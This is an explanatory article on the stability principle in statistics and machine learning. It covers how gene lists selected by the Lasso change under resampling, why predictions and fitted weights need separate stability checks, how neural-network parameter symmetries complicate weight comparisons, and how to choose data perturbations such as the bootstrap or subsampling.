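# The Stability Principle for Interpreting Machine-Learning Models: Choosing Perturbations and Stability Measures

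## What the stability principle asks of a model

In statistics and machine learning, the stability principle is the rule that a conclusion from a fitted model deserves trust only if it still holds after reasonable changes to the data and to the method used to reach it. The Berkeley statistician Bin Yu stated it in general form in *Stability* (2013). It matters more to people who fit a model to learn about the world than to people who only want its predictions.

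Suppose a research group measures the activity of 5,000 genes in blood samples from 200 patients, some of whom have a disease. The group fits a model to predict who has the disease, finds that it relies on five genes, and reports those genes as drivers of the disease. A colleague then refits the same kind of model on 180 of the patients, picked at random. The new model predicts about as well, but it relies on two of the original genes and three others. Leaving out 20 patients changed the list, so the group might have reported different genes if it had stopped recruiting slightly earlier.

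In *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026) selected ten genes whose activity in the blood separates people with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from healthy people, then reran the entire selection on 200 resampled versions of their patient data. In 199 of the 200 runs, the resulting model separated the two groups perfectly in a second set of patients from a different hospital. But the runs selected 109 different genes in total, and S100A8, the gene with the largest weight in the original model, appeared in only 41.5% of runs. This is partly because the task was easy. About 83% of the genes they could measure differ significantly between sepsis patients and healthy people, so a great many short lists of genes separate the groups well, and the data hardly determine which list is selected.

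Cancer researchers had found the same thing long before. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, found that breast-cancer gene lists derived from 600 samples each shared only about 17% of their genes on average. Yet even with 300 samples, the outcomes the lists predicted agreed about 95% of the time.

### The working terms

All of these studies use supervised learning, which fits a rule that predicts a known outcome (disease or no disease) from measured inputs, called features. Each gene's activity is one feature. The simplest rules multiply each feature by a number, called a fitted weight, and add up the results. The learning method sets these weights from the data. The rule's output for a patient is its prediction.

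Analysts test a model's predictions on held-out data, which they don't use for fitting. In cross-validation, they divide the patients into blocks, fit the model on all blocks but one, measure the error on the block left out, and repeat until each block has been left out once. They use the bootstrap instead to estimate how much a result varies. They draw patients from the original data with replacement to make many new data sets of the same size, in which some patients appear more than once and others not at all, and refit the model on each.

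The Lasso is the method that most often turns thousands of genes into a handful. It is linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\sum_{i}\Big(Y_i - \sum_{j} X_{ij}\,\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |\beta_j|$$

Here $Y$ holds the outcomes, $X$ is the table of features (with a row $i$ for each patient and a column $j$ for each feature) and $\beta$ is the list of weights. The fitted weights, written $\hat\beta$, are the ones that make this total as small as possible. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute weights, multiplied by a penalty $\lambda$ that the analyst usually picks by cross-validation. Raising $\lambda$ pushes more weights to exactly zero, and the Lasso selects the features whose weights remain non-zero. Many genes rise and fall together, and Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning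 for Discovery* that the Lasso may keep only one feature from a correlated group. Adding or removing a few patients can then change which feature it keeps.

### Stable with respect to what

Yu argues that a reproducible finding must at least show "stability of statistical results relative to 'reasonable' perturbations" of the data and of the model, where a perturbation is a deliberate change. Her own example comes from brain imaging. Collaborators at Berkeley's Gallant Lab scanned people while they watched films, and Lasso models predicted the signal in each small cube of visual cortex from features of the film. The sessions gave about two hours of data, but the experimenter could as easily have chosen ten minutes more or less, within the limits of cost and of how long a person can lie in a scanner. A claim about which visual features drive a patch of cortex shouldn't depend on that choice,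 so it should hold up when the analyst removes a small share of the data. The gene group's recruitment date is arbitrary in the same way.

Most of the tools are older than the principle. Yu traces subsampling to 1946, the jackknife (which leaves out observations and recomputes the result) to 1949 and the bootstrap to 1979. She added the claim that they all serve one general requirement, which applies to any conclusion and extends to changes of model. Allen and colleagues instead trace the idea to a 2010 method by Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann, who refitted the Lasso on random subsamples and kept the features it selected most often. They use "stability principle" for random changes to the data alone. It helps to check which version an author means, because a gene list that passes the narrower test may never have been tested with a second learning method.

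Under either version, saying "the model is stable" is incomplete, because stability, Yu writes, is well defined only relative to a particular aim and a particular perturbation. The sepsis study shows why the aim is needed. Across the same 200 resamples, the ability to tell sepsis from health barely changed, while the gene list kept changing. Reporting only that "the signature was stable under the bootstrap" would be right about the classification and badly wrong about the genes. The perturbation matters just as much, since a list of five genes might stay the same when any one patient is removed but change substantially when twenty are. It might also stay the same without those twenty and then change when another laboratory rescales the measurements.

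Removing patients also makes weak effects harder to detect, because the sample is smaller, so a gene with a real but modest role may drop off the list. Yu thinks this caution is tolerable, perhaps even desirable, given how much scientists over-claim. Whether a given study should be this cautious depends on what the team will do with the list. A team choosing one gene for an expensive drug programme has good reason to be strict, but a team that can run fifty cheap follow-up experiments may lose more by missing a real gene than by testing a false one.

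In later work, Yu prefers the word "appropriate" to "reasonable", meaning that knowledge of the field and of how the data were generated justifies the change. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, likewise judge changes by the problem being studied and expect analysts to write down their reasons. Competent people can still disagree about which changes qualify.

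### The four parts of a stability check

Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, which appeared in its journal version in 2020, turned the principle into something an analyst can compute. They begin with a stability target, written $T(D, \lambda)$: the result whose steadiness is in question, as obtained from data set $D$ by method $\lambda$. (In the Lasso formula $\lambda$ was a penalty. Here it labels any choice of method, and a particular penalty is one such choice.) The analyst then picks a set of data perturbations $\mathbf{D}$ and a set of model perturbations $\Lambda$, and computes the target for every combination:

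$$\{\, T(D, \lambda) : D \in \mathbf{D},\ \lambda \in \Lambda \,\}$$

The result is a collection of answers, where an ordinary analysis would give one. Finally, a stability measure, $s(T; \mathbf{D}, \Lambda)$, summarizes the collection as a number, a range or a plot. For the gene study, the parts might look like this.

| Part | Symbol | In the gene study |
|---|---|---|
| Stability target | $T(D, \lambda)$ | The five genes that a method ranks highest |
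| Data perturbations | $\mathbf{D}$ | 100 random subsets of 180 patients |
| Model perturbations | $\Lambda$ | The Lasso, a random forest and gradient boosting |
| Stability measure | $s(T; \mathbf{D}, \Lambda)$ | The share of all lists in which each gene appears |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors so far. Running three methods on 100 subsets gives 300 lists of five genes, or 1,500 places in total. Suppose the group's five original genes appear in 291, 246, 120, 66 and 27 of the lists (the numbers are invented). It would be reasonable to report the first two in the paper, but not the other three. Genes that the group never mentioned fill half of the 1,500 places.

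Even in this small example, the analyst has to decide whether to pool the lists from different methods. A gene that appears in 120 of 300 lists might appear in 40% of the lists from every method. Or the random forest might pick it every time and the other two methods hardly ever, in which case the result would reflect how random forests work as much as it reflects the gene. The pooled percentage is the same in both cases. Yu and Kumbier also point out that if the measure combines results from different methods, the analyst has to put them on a comparable scale first. The target here is a list of fixed length because a Lasso weight and a random-forest importance score are in different units, so their average would be meaningless.

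Besides a gene list, $T$ could be the model's predictions or a saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. For saliency maps, Yu and Kumbier suggest reporting the range of each pixel's saliency across several network designs.

### How it differs from sampling variability and robustness

Sampling variability is how much a result would change if someone collected the data again under the same conditions. Yu and Kumbier treat it as a special case of stability. When $\Lambda$ contains a single method and $\mathbf{D}$ contains data sets drawn from a probability distribution that the analyst has good grounds to believe in, the spread of $T$ is ordinary sampling variability. If the data sets are bootstrap resamples and the target is a single number, the range between two percentiles is a bootstrap confidence interval. If $\Lambda$ and $\mathbf{D}$ also include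 other defensible choices, Yu and Kumbier call that range a perturbation interval.

Yu and Kumbier have two reasons for going further, one of which concerns the distribution. The distribution describes something researchers physically did if they sampled or assigned people at random, but it is only an assumption if they studied whoever came to the clinic. Yu and Kumbier complain that practitioners seldom defend this assumption and then take the resulting error bars very seriously.

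The other reason is that analysts make decisions that resampling does not vary. Rewolinski and Yu used 19 versions of one hospital data set, each prepared by a different graduate student, covering more than 43,000 children with head injuries. The students worked from the same documentation and the same clinician's advice, but they handled missing and contradictory entries very differently. One published rule for deciding which children need a CT scan had a false-negative rate (the share of serious injuries it misses) that ranged from 0.05% to 0.38% across the 19 versions. That spread was of the same order as the spread from bootstrapping each student's version. A confidence interval from any single version would not have reflected the variation between versions.

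Robustness is closely related to stability. Yu and Kumbier note that in statistics, robustness has traditionally referred to how well a method performs across a range of distributions. For example, an estimate of an average may work well for bell-shaped data but poorly when extreme values are more common. Stability in their sense is broader, since it also covers many other choices, from the wording of the original question to the algorithm, though they grant that "at a high level, stability is about robustness". A robust version of the Lasso might protect the gene list against a few extreme measurements, but not against a change in how the samples were normalised.

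### What interpretation means here

The gene group went beyond prediction when it read five genes off its model, and the stability principle applies especially to that step. In *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships contained in the data or learned by the model. They judge an interpretation by three criteria.

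Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data, and analysts usually measure it on held-out data. They can't learn about a disease from a model that can't predict it. Murdoch and colleagues add that the test data must resemble the population of interest. The sepsis study shows why, since the model that distinguished septic patients from healthy people so well also labelled 70 of 75 intensive-care patients without infection as septic.

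Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the interpretation method captures what the model learned. This is hardly a problem for a Lasso with five non-zero weights, because the weights are the model. For a neural network, the analyst needs a second technique to extract an explanation, and that explanation can be wrong even if the model is good.

Relevancy means that the result gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. A biologist may want to know which genes matter, while a doctor may want to know why a particular patient's predicted risk is high.

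Stability isn't a fourth item on their list. They call it "a prerequisite for trustworthy interpretations", and they spell out the consequence for sparse models: if small changes in the data alter the signs or sizes of the weights, nobody should interpret the weights. But their definition covers two kinds of knowledge, and the prerequisite bites differently on each. One of their examples is a list of seven if–then rules, learned from 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, that predicts who will have a stroke within a year. Retraining can change such rules a good deal. For a hospital that uses this list and wants to understand how it reaches its predictions, that does little harm, because the hospital is asking about one fixed model. For a researcher who wants to know what causes or even accompanies stroke, it is a serious problem. The gene group is in the researcher's position. (Its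 word "drivers" overreaches in any case. Methods of this kind find associations, and as Murdoch and colleagues stress, they can't establish which of them are causal.)

### The order of the choices

A conclusion can pass a stability check and still be false. Allen and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient for reliability, since a linear model that fits badly can repeatedly select the same misleading features. Yu and Kumbier account for this in their wider framework, PCS, which stands for predictability, computability and stability. Predictability means that a model has to predict well enough before anyone interprets it. Computability limits which stability checks are practical, because each check requires many refits, and a method that takes a week to fit can't realistically be run 300 times. Stability applies at every stage, from framing the question to reading the results,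 and analysts record their judgement calls so that others can inspect them.

For someone about to run a check on a supervised model, the choices come in roughly this order:

1. What should stay stable: the predictions, the weights, a list of selected features, a ranking.
2. Which other data sets the analyst could reasonably have had.
3. Which other methods a reasonable analyst could have used, and how poorly a model may predict before it drops out.
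4. How to measure the change in the target, and how much change is too much.
5. How to report the result, and what to do if the target turns out to be unstable.

The first four should come before the computing starts. Analysts commonly choose an accuracy measure in advance, and Rewolinski and Yu want them to do the same for stability. Otherwise the gene group could find its five-gene list unstable, try a ranking, then a list of biological pathways, and publish whichever happened to be stable. Moving to a new target after a failed check is legitimate and often sensible, but Yu and Kumbier warn that doing so on the same data risks overfitting. They suggest finding the stable targets on the training data and then evaluating them on held-out data, or collecting new data first.

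## Choosing what should stay stable: predictions or fitted weights

An analyst who runs a stability check first has to choose its target, and the two obvious candidates are the model's predictions and its fitted weights. A check on one isn't necessarily a check on both. The weights determine the predictions, but very different weights can give almost the same predictions, and in some models exactly the same ones.

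### Two distances between the same two models

Take two linear models with weights $a$ and $b$, fitted to two versions of the same data. Suppose that each feature is centred, meaning that the analyst has subtracted its average, and that the models have the same intercept. For a patient with features $x$, the models predict $x'a$ and $x'b$ (each feature times its weight, added up), apart from the shared intercept. The predictions therefore differ by $x'(a-b)$. Squaring this and averaging over patients gives the mean squared prediction gap:

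$$E\left[(x'a - x'b)^2\right] = (a-b)'\,\Sigma\,(a-b)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features everywhere else. The squared gap between the weights has the same form without $\Sigma$:

$$(a-b)'(a-b)$$

If every feature has variance 1 and no two are correlated, the two gaps are equal. Otherwise they can be far apart.

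Suppose two genes each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. One fit gives them the weights (2, 0) and another gives (0, 2), so the difference is (2, −2). The squared weight gap is $2^2 + (-2)^2 = 8$, while the mean squared prediction gap is $4 + 4 - 2 \times 0.99 \times 4 = 0.08$. The two predictions for a patient therefore typically differ by about 0.28, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 2 in each model's predictions. A doctor who used the predictions would hardly notice a switch between the models, but a biologist who read the weights would conclude from one model that only the first gene matters and from the other that only the second does.

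An analyst can't tell which situation they are in from the size of the weight gap alone. If the second fit had been (4, 2), the difference would have been (2, 2), and the squared weight gap would again have been 8. But the mean squared prediction gap would have been 15.92, about 200 times as large, because raising both weights together changes the predictions far more than moving weight from one gene to its near-copy.

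For the same reason, the data give only imprecise estimates of the individual weights. Suppose the outcome is the sum of the two genes plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a team fits linear regression with no penalty to 200 patients. The standard error of each weight is about 0.5, but the standard error of their sum is only 0.07. The team learns that the weights add up to about 2, but learns very little about how to divide that total between the genes. Yu notes that correlation among features makes significance tests on individual weights unreliable even in models with few features.

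Simulations in *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)* (Lim and Yu, 2015) show the same pattern. With 100 observations and 300 features, raising the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9 in the low-noise setting more than tripled the error in the Lasso's weights, while the error in its predictions grew by about half.

### Ties in the Lasso

The Lasso penalizes the sum of absolute weights, so it gives (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) the same penalty. When two features are nearly identical, small chance differences in the sample therefore determine how the Lasso divides the weight between them.

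Sometimes the tie is exact. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, proves that all Lasso solutions for one data set and one penalty have the same fitted values, which are the predictions for the observations used in fitting. If two solutions had different fitted values, a mixture of the two would have a lower squared error than the average of theirs and no larger a penalty, so it would beat both, and neither could have been a solution. The proof puts no such limit on the weights. In an example with 5 observations and 10 features, Tibshirani solved the same problem with two algorithms and got these non-zero weights:

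| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | −0.893 | 0.620 | 0.375 | 0.497 |
| Second algorithm | −0.893 | 0.869 | 0.624 | 0 |

The fourth feature has a nonzero weight in one solution and zero weight in the other, although both use the same data and penalty. Their fitted values can agree only if the fourth feature equals the average of the second and third in all five observations (up to rounding). A solution can therefore use the fourth feature directly or add half of its weight to each of the other two.

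Tibshirani shows that the Lasso solution is unique with probability one if the features come from a continuous distribution, so exact ties arise mainly with discrete features, such as yes/no answers, or features processed after measurement. He also shows that two tied solutions never give a feature opposite signs, whereas ordinary regression with more features than observations always has solutions that do. But a unique solution can still be unstable. For the two genes with correlation 0.99, each sample of continuous measurements has exactly one Lasso solution, which may change completely if a few patients are removed from the sample.

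### Agreement holds only for inputs like those tested

For a patient whose first gene is at 1 and whose second is at 0, the gene model with weights (2, 0) predicts 2, and the one with weights (0, 2) predicts 0.

Such a patient is extremely unusual in the original population. The difference between the two genes has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a difference of 1 is about seven standard deviations from the average. A held-out sample from the same hospital would almost certainly contain nobody like this, so the models would appear to agree everywhere. But a drug that blocked one gene but not the other could produce many such patients, and the biologist may want to predict its effect.

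A smaller change can have the same effect. If the genes had a correlation of 0.5 in another hospital's patients, the mean squared prediction gap would be 4 instead of 0.08, and the models would typically disagree by 2, which is as much as their predictions vary from patient to patient. Tibshirani's two solutions can also disagree on new data. Their predictions are identical for the five original observations but differ by 0.497 for a new observation whose fourth feature is 1 and whose other features are 0.

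Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe the equivalent problem for neural networks. Some changes to a network's weights leave its average loss unchanged over one distribution of data. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, for example by its squared error. Two networks related by such a change should perform similarly on data from that distribution, but they may not on data from another.

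A report of stable predictions should therefore name the inputs on which the analyst compared the models, and those inputs should resemble the ones the model will meet in use. This is easier than it may sound, because measuring agreement requires only the features. A team planning to use its model in a second hospital can run all its refits on that hospital's current patients and see whether the predictions agree, long before anyone knows who became ill. (It can't measure accuracy there until the outcomes arrive.)

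### Small changes in weights, large changes in predictions

Fitted weights can also look stable when predictions are not, often because of the units. Suppose a model uses white blood cells per microlitre, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and refitting moves the weight from 0.003 to 0.004. The squared weight gap is only 0.000001, but the mean squared prediction gap is $0.001^2 \times 2000^2 = 4$. If the analyst writes the same two models in thousands of cells, the weights become 3 and 4 and the squared weight gap becomes 1, although each model's predictions are unchanged.

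Dividing every feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, and anyone who compares weights should do this or something similar. But correlation between features can still make small weight changes add up to a large change in predictions. Suppose there are 100 features with variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and each weight rises by 0.1. Someone checking the weights one at a time would probably see little change, and the squared weight gap is only 1. The mean squared prediction gap is 50.5, because the features tend to be high together and the effects of the small increases add up.

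### Why neural-network weights can't be compared directly

The two gene models have different weights but nearly the same predictions. Two neural networks with different weights can make exactly the same predictions for every possible input.

A simple network has a layer of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a fixed function to it, and adds the result to the output after multiplying it by an outgoing weight. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with two hidden units might compute

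$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Swapping the two units, so that the first one handles $x_2$, doesn't change the function, because the order of addition doesn't matter. But comparing the weights position by position would give a squared gap of 36.

Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of $d$ units has $d!$ possible orders, or 3,628,800 for ten units. Training usually starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect two runs with different seeds to put units with the same role in the same position. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that reordering works with any activation function, while each ReLU unit can also be rescaled by any positive factor, which isn't true of units with smoother functions such as tanh. For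 example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. A more limited change works for tanh units, whose incoming and outgoing weights can both have their signs flipped.

The weights of a large language model can change in even more ways without changing its predictions. These models use transformers, networks built from "attention heads", which weigh the parts of a text against one another. Zhao and colleagues show that the predictions stay the same if the heads are reordered along with their weights, or if one weight matrix inside a head is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse.

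An analyst can remove some of this freedom before comparing weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), which tries to recover how data drifted over time from the weights of trained models, first matches the hidden units across seeds. It describes each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, averages the descriptions at each position across the seeds, and reorders each network's units to match those averages as closely as possible. It then recomputes the averages and repeats the process. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents algorithms that reorder the units of independently trained networks so that the networks are in the same "basin", meaning that the loss doesn't rise much along the straight line between their weights.

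Zhao and colleagues describe hidden symmetries, which neither reordering nor rescaling accounts for. For example, a ReLU unit whose incoming weight is 0 outputs zero whether its added constant is 0 or −1, so the data can't determine that constant.

Comparing the activity of hidden units instead of their weights doesn't necessarily help either. Researchers often compute how similar a network's hidden activity is for each pair of inputs, and this table of similarities doesn't depend on the order of the units. But Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that the table can still change a great deal while the function stays fixed. For example, adding a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero changes the hidden activity but not the output. Among small ReLU networks trained to report whether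 exactly one of two inputs is on, they found some with exactly the same function but nearly uncorrelated similarity tables, and others with different functions but highly correlated tables.

They also found a partial remedy. Under certain conditions, the versions of a network with the smallest total squared weights all share one similarity table. That would make the internals comparable if training reaches such a version, which an analyst would have to show.

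For most stability checks, comparing predictions is much simpler than comparing fitted weights. It also works across methods. A random forest has no weights that correspond to the Lasso's, but both can predict the same patient's risk.

### Lim and Yu's reasons for comparing fitted values

Lim and Yu faced this choice for the Lasso, where reordering isn't an issue. They wanted to pick the penalty at which Lasso refits on subsets of the data agreed best. They compared the refits by their fitted values, and they acknowledge that this seems odd, since they cared about the weights too.

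They first computed the distance between each pair of weight vectors, but found that these distances varied too wildly to be useful when the weights depended strongly on one another, which happens often when there are many features. Rescaling didn't fix this. Because the weights affect the regression function (the average outcome for given features) only through $X\beta$, and estimating this function was their main goal, they compared $X\hat\beta$ across refits instead.

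Their other argument is about the limits of a finite sample. If the features are highly correlated, different combinations of the same number of features may fit about equally well, so refits on different subsets of the data may well choose different combinations. Lim and Yu typically used ten refits, one for each block left out in cross-validation, and any measure based on the weights is very noisy with so few.

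I would be a mistake to read this as a general case against checking weights.

The noise argument is weaker with several hundred refits, which are enough to estimate how often each feature appears. A penalty chosen for stable predictions can still give an unstable list of features, so anyone who wants to interpret the list has to check its stability too.

### "Estimation stability" is about predictions

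Lim and Yu's "estimation stability" measures how much the fitted values vary across refits, relative to their average size. "Estimation" here refers to estimating the regression function, although the name seems to describe the estimated weights. The same paper adds to the confusion by using "estimation error" for the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones, which Lim and Yu know because they simulated the data.

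Estimation stability differs from prediction error because it compares predictions with other predictions rather than with outcomes. Yu (2013) blurs this distinction by saying that cross-validation aims at "prediction stability", although cross-validation computes error on held-out data.

A model that predicts the same risk for everyone, whatever the data, is perfectly stable but useless. Two models can also be equally accurate but make different predictions. Suppose that the outcome is the sum of two uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One model uses only the first feature and the other only the second, each with a weight of 1. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but the mean squared difference between their predictions is 2.

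Accuracy limits how much two models can disagree. If each has a root mean square error of $e$ on the same patients, the root mean square difference between their predictions is at most $2e$. Two very accurate models must therefore nearly agree on those patients. When errors are larger, similar error rates are weak evidence of stable predictions, because two mediocre models may give the same patient quite different risks.

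### Algorithmic stability in learning theory

Learning theorists use "stability" in another sense. In Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, the question is how much a model's loss can change when one observation leaves the training data. Write $A_S$ for the model that a method fits to data set $S$, $S^{\setminus i}$ for the same data without observation $i$, and $\ell(A_S, z)$ for the model's loss on an observation $z$. The method has uniform stability $\beta$ (here a single number, not a list of weights) if

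$$\left|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)\right| \le \beta \quad \text{for every } S,\ i \text{ and } z$$

The purpose is to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. If the loss is never above $M$ and there are $m$ training observations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

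where $R$ is the expected loss on new data and $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the average loss on the training data. The bound is useful when $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, because $4m\beta$ then stays constant and everything added to the training loss shrinks as the data grow. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that this holds for several methods that penalize squared weights, including a form of ridge regression (linear regression with such a penalty).

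None of this concerns the weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes uniform stability as the most common definition and points out that it favours no particular form of model. Shuffling a network's hidden units after every fit would not change the method's stability.

Strictly, the definition compares losses, not predictions. If the true outcome is 1, predictions of 0 and 2 have the same squared error even though they are far apart. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes uniform stability as a worst-case difference in predictions, but its formula compares losses. Bousquet and Elisseeff separately define classification stability, which directly compares a classifier's scores before they are turned into labels, because a label can only flip or stay the same. Analysts face a similar choice between comparing predicted risks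 and comparing labels, since a risk that moves from 49% to 51% may flip the label while one that moves from 51% to 99% doesn't.

Uniform stability is also a worst-case property over every possible data set, so a method can lack it and still behave well on the data at hand. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) proves that the Lasso isn't uniformly stable and that its stability bound is far worse than that of regression with a squared penalty. That is a good reason to be careful with the Lasso, but it doesn't show that the Lasso's predictions are unstable for a particular set of patients, and finding that out requires refitting on those patients' data.

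| Term | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Prediction-based stability | Predictions from different fits, for the same inputs |
| "Estimation stability" in Lim and Yu | Fitted values from different fits, relative to their average size |
| "Estimation error" in Lim and Yu | Fitted weights and true weights |
| Prediction error | Predictions and outcomes |
| Uniform stability in Bousquet and Elisseeff | Losses with and without one training observation, in the worst case |

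### When weights are a fair target

Weights are worth checking when they have a definite meaning and are identifiable, which means that unlimited data from the same source would leave only one possible value for each. The weight on Tibshirani's fourth feature is not identifiable if that feature always equals the average of two others. A neural network's weights are not identifiable either, but sometimes they can vary only in known ways. Zhao and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, the function a tanh network computes determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips, so one can compare such networks after accounting for both.

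Identifiability is only a minimum requirement for checking the stability of individual weights. The weights of the two genes with correlation 0.99 are identifiable, but a team would need about 10,000 patients to estimate each one as precisely as it could with 200 patients if the genes were uncorrelated. With 200 patients, a stability check on the weights would mostly show that the genes are correlated.

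The meaning of a weight also depends on which other features are in the model. If the outcome is the sum of the two genes, the first gene has a weight of 1 when both are included and 1.99 when the second is left out. Both weights are correct, but they measure different things, so it would be a mistake to average them or treat the gap as instability. A gene's weight can easily change in this way with the Lasso, which may select different genes alongside it in each refit.

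Weights are a good target in a designed experiment, where researchers vary each feature independently and so remove the correlation between features. They are also a good target when people will use the weights themselves, as when doctors add up points from a published risk score, or when a weight estimates a physical quantity.

Even then, stable weights can be wrong. Ridge regression tends to split weight evenly between near-copies because it penalizes squared weights, and $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2 + 0^2$. Suppose the true weights of the two genes are 2 and 0. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights, added to the mean squared error, ridge regression gives about 1.04 and 0.86 even with unlimited data. Refits on large samples would agree almost perfectly, and all would give a substantial weight to the gene whose true weight is 0. Anyone who finds stable weights under a penalty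 should try a different penalty before believing them.

### Matching the target to the claim

The target should be whatever the conclusion is about. A claim about forecasts needs stable predictions, and a claim that a feature matters needs its own test. For the group that reported five disease genes, the possible claims might look like this:

| Claim | What to check |
|---|---|
| The model can predict who has the disease | Accuracy on held-out patients, and agreement between refits on patients like those it will be used for |
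| Gene A is linked to the disease once the other four are accounted for | The sign and size of gene A's weight, with the same five genes in every refit |
| Gene A is one of the five most useful genes | Whether gene A stays in the top five when the whole selection is rerun |
| A group of correlated genes carries the signal | The group's combined contribution |
| Blocking gene A would reduce the disease | A stability check can't settle this; it needs an experiment or other causal evidence |

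Checking the predictions first is sensible even for a team that only cares about genes. If predictions for the same patients vary across refits, the refits don't share one relationship for the weights to describe. If the predictions are stable, the team may be able to use the model for similar patients, but it still doesn't know which genes matter.

The separate test for a feature also has to be chosen carefully. One natural test is to remove the gene, refit the model and see how much worse it predicts. With the two correlated genes, where the outcome is their sum plus noise with variance 1, removing either gene raises the mean squared error by only about 0.02, because the other carries nearly the same information. Removing both raises it by 3.98. A team that tested the genes one at a time would consistently find that neither matters much. That result would be stable, and it would correctly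 show that the model can predict almost as well without either one of the genes, but it would badly mislead anyone asking whether the genes are related to the disease.

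## Choosing data perturbations

Once the gene group has chosen a target, it needs other versions of its data on which to recompute that target. According to Yu and Kumbier, a data perturbation should mimic a process that could have produced the data but did not. Redrawing the patients meets this criterion because the group could easily have recruited a slightly different 200. Shuffling each gene's values among the patients doesn't, because it combines one patient's level of the first gene with another patient's level of the second, and no study would produce such people.

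The right perturbation therefore depends on how the data arose, and Allen and colleagues admit that it isn't always clear which one is appropriate.

### Independent rows

The simplest case is a table whose rows are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and one patient's presence has no bearing on another's. Yu remarks that statisticians easily agree on taking subsamples or bootstrap samples in this case. The training sets from cross-validation also work, and the analyst has usually fitted a model to each of them already. All of these schemes represent uncertainty about which patients happened to enter the study.

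Yu and Rebecca Barter work through such a choice in *Continuous Responses and Least Squares*, a chapter of their textbook *Veridical Data Science* (which shares its title with Yu and Kumbier's paper). They predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, from living area. They consider the bootstrap reasonable because one house's inclusion in the data didn't affect another's, although the houses aren't a random sample. They make 100 bootstrapped versions of the training data, add noise to the areas, and fit two kinds of straight line to each version. On held-out houses, each measure of average error varies by less than $3,000 across all the fits, and the predictions for individual houses barely change.

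Yet very few of the resulting prediction ranges contained the house's actual sale price. Refitting shows how uncertain the line is, but not how far individual sale prices are from it, and the root mean square error on held-out houses was about $49,000. Anyone who read the narrow ranges as price forecasts would be badly overconfident.

Resampling also can't show anything that is absent from the original rows. The Ames training data cover sales from January 2006 to August 2008. In *An Introduction to Prediction Problems*, another chapter of the textbook, Yu and Barter note that typical home values in Ames rose from about $190,000 in 2010 to about $240,000 in 2020. Bootstrapping the old sales would not have shown any sign of this rise. Likewise, if the gene group's clinic mostly saw severe cases, every resample will contain mostly severe cases.

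### Perturbation size

Perturbations also differ in how much they change the data. In 10-fold cross-validation, each training set omits a tenth of the patients, so any two training sets share eight tenths of all the patients, or 8/9 of their own rows. Two random 70% subsamples share about 70% of their rows. If the analyst splits the data into halves, the two halves share none. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct patients, because 200 draws miss any given patient with probability

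$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^{200} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose the target is the average activity of one gene. The last column below shows the typical difference between the averages from two training sets, divided by the typical difference between the averages from two entirely new studies of 200 patients each.

| Scheme | Distinct patients in each training set | Share also in another training set | Typical gap between averages |
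|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one patient out | 199 | 99.5% | 0.07 |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 180 | 89% | 0.35 |
| Random 80% subsamples | 160 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Random 70% subsamples | 140 | 70% | 0.65 |
| Random 50% subsamples | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Bootstrap | about 127 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Two halves of one split | 100 | 0% | 1.41 |

For random subsamples that hold a fraction $f$ of the patients, the multiple is $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. Agreement across the ten folds is easy to obtain, since the averages differ by only about a third as much as those of two new studies would. With bootstrap samples or random 50% subsamples, the averages differ by about as much as those of two new studies, which is a good reason to prefer these methods for estimating what another study of the same size would have found. When the result is a single number, the analyst can also correct for the overlap by rescaling the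 spread, as the jackknife does, but a list of genes has no such simple correction.

The measured stability also depends on which results the analyst compares. *Identification of long non-coding transcripts with feature selection* compared the list of features from its full training set with the lists from 100 random 80% subsamples of that set. This is an easier test than comparing the subsamples with one another, because the full set contains every row of each subsample. For an average, the typical gap between a subsample and the full set would be about 30% smaller than the gap between two subsamples.

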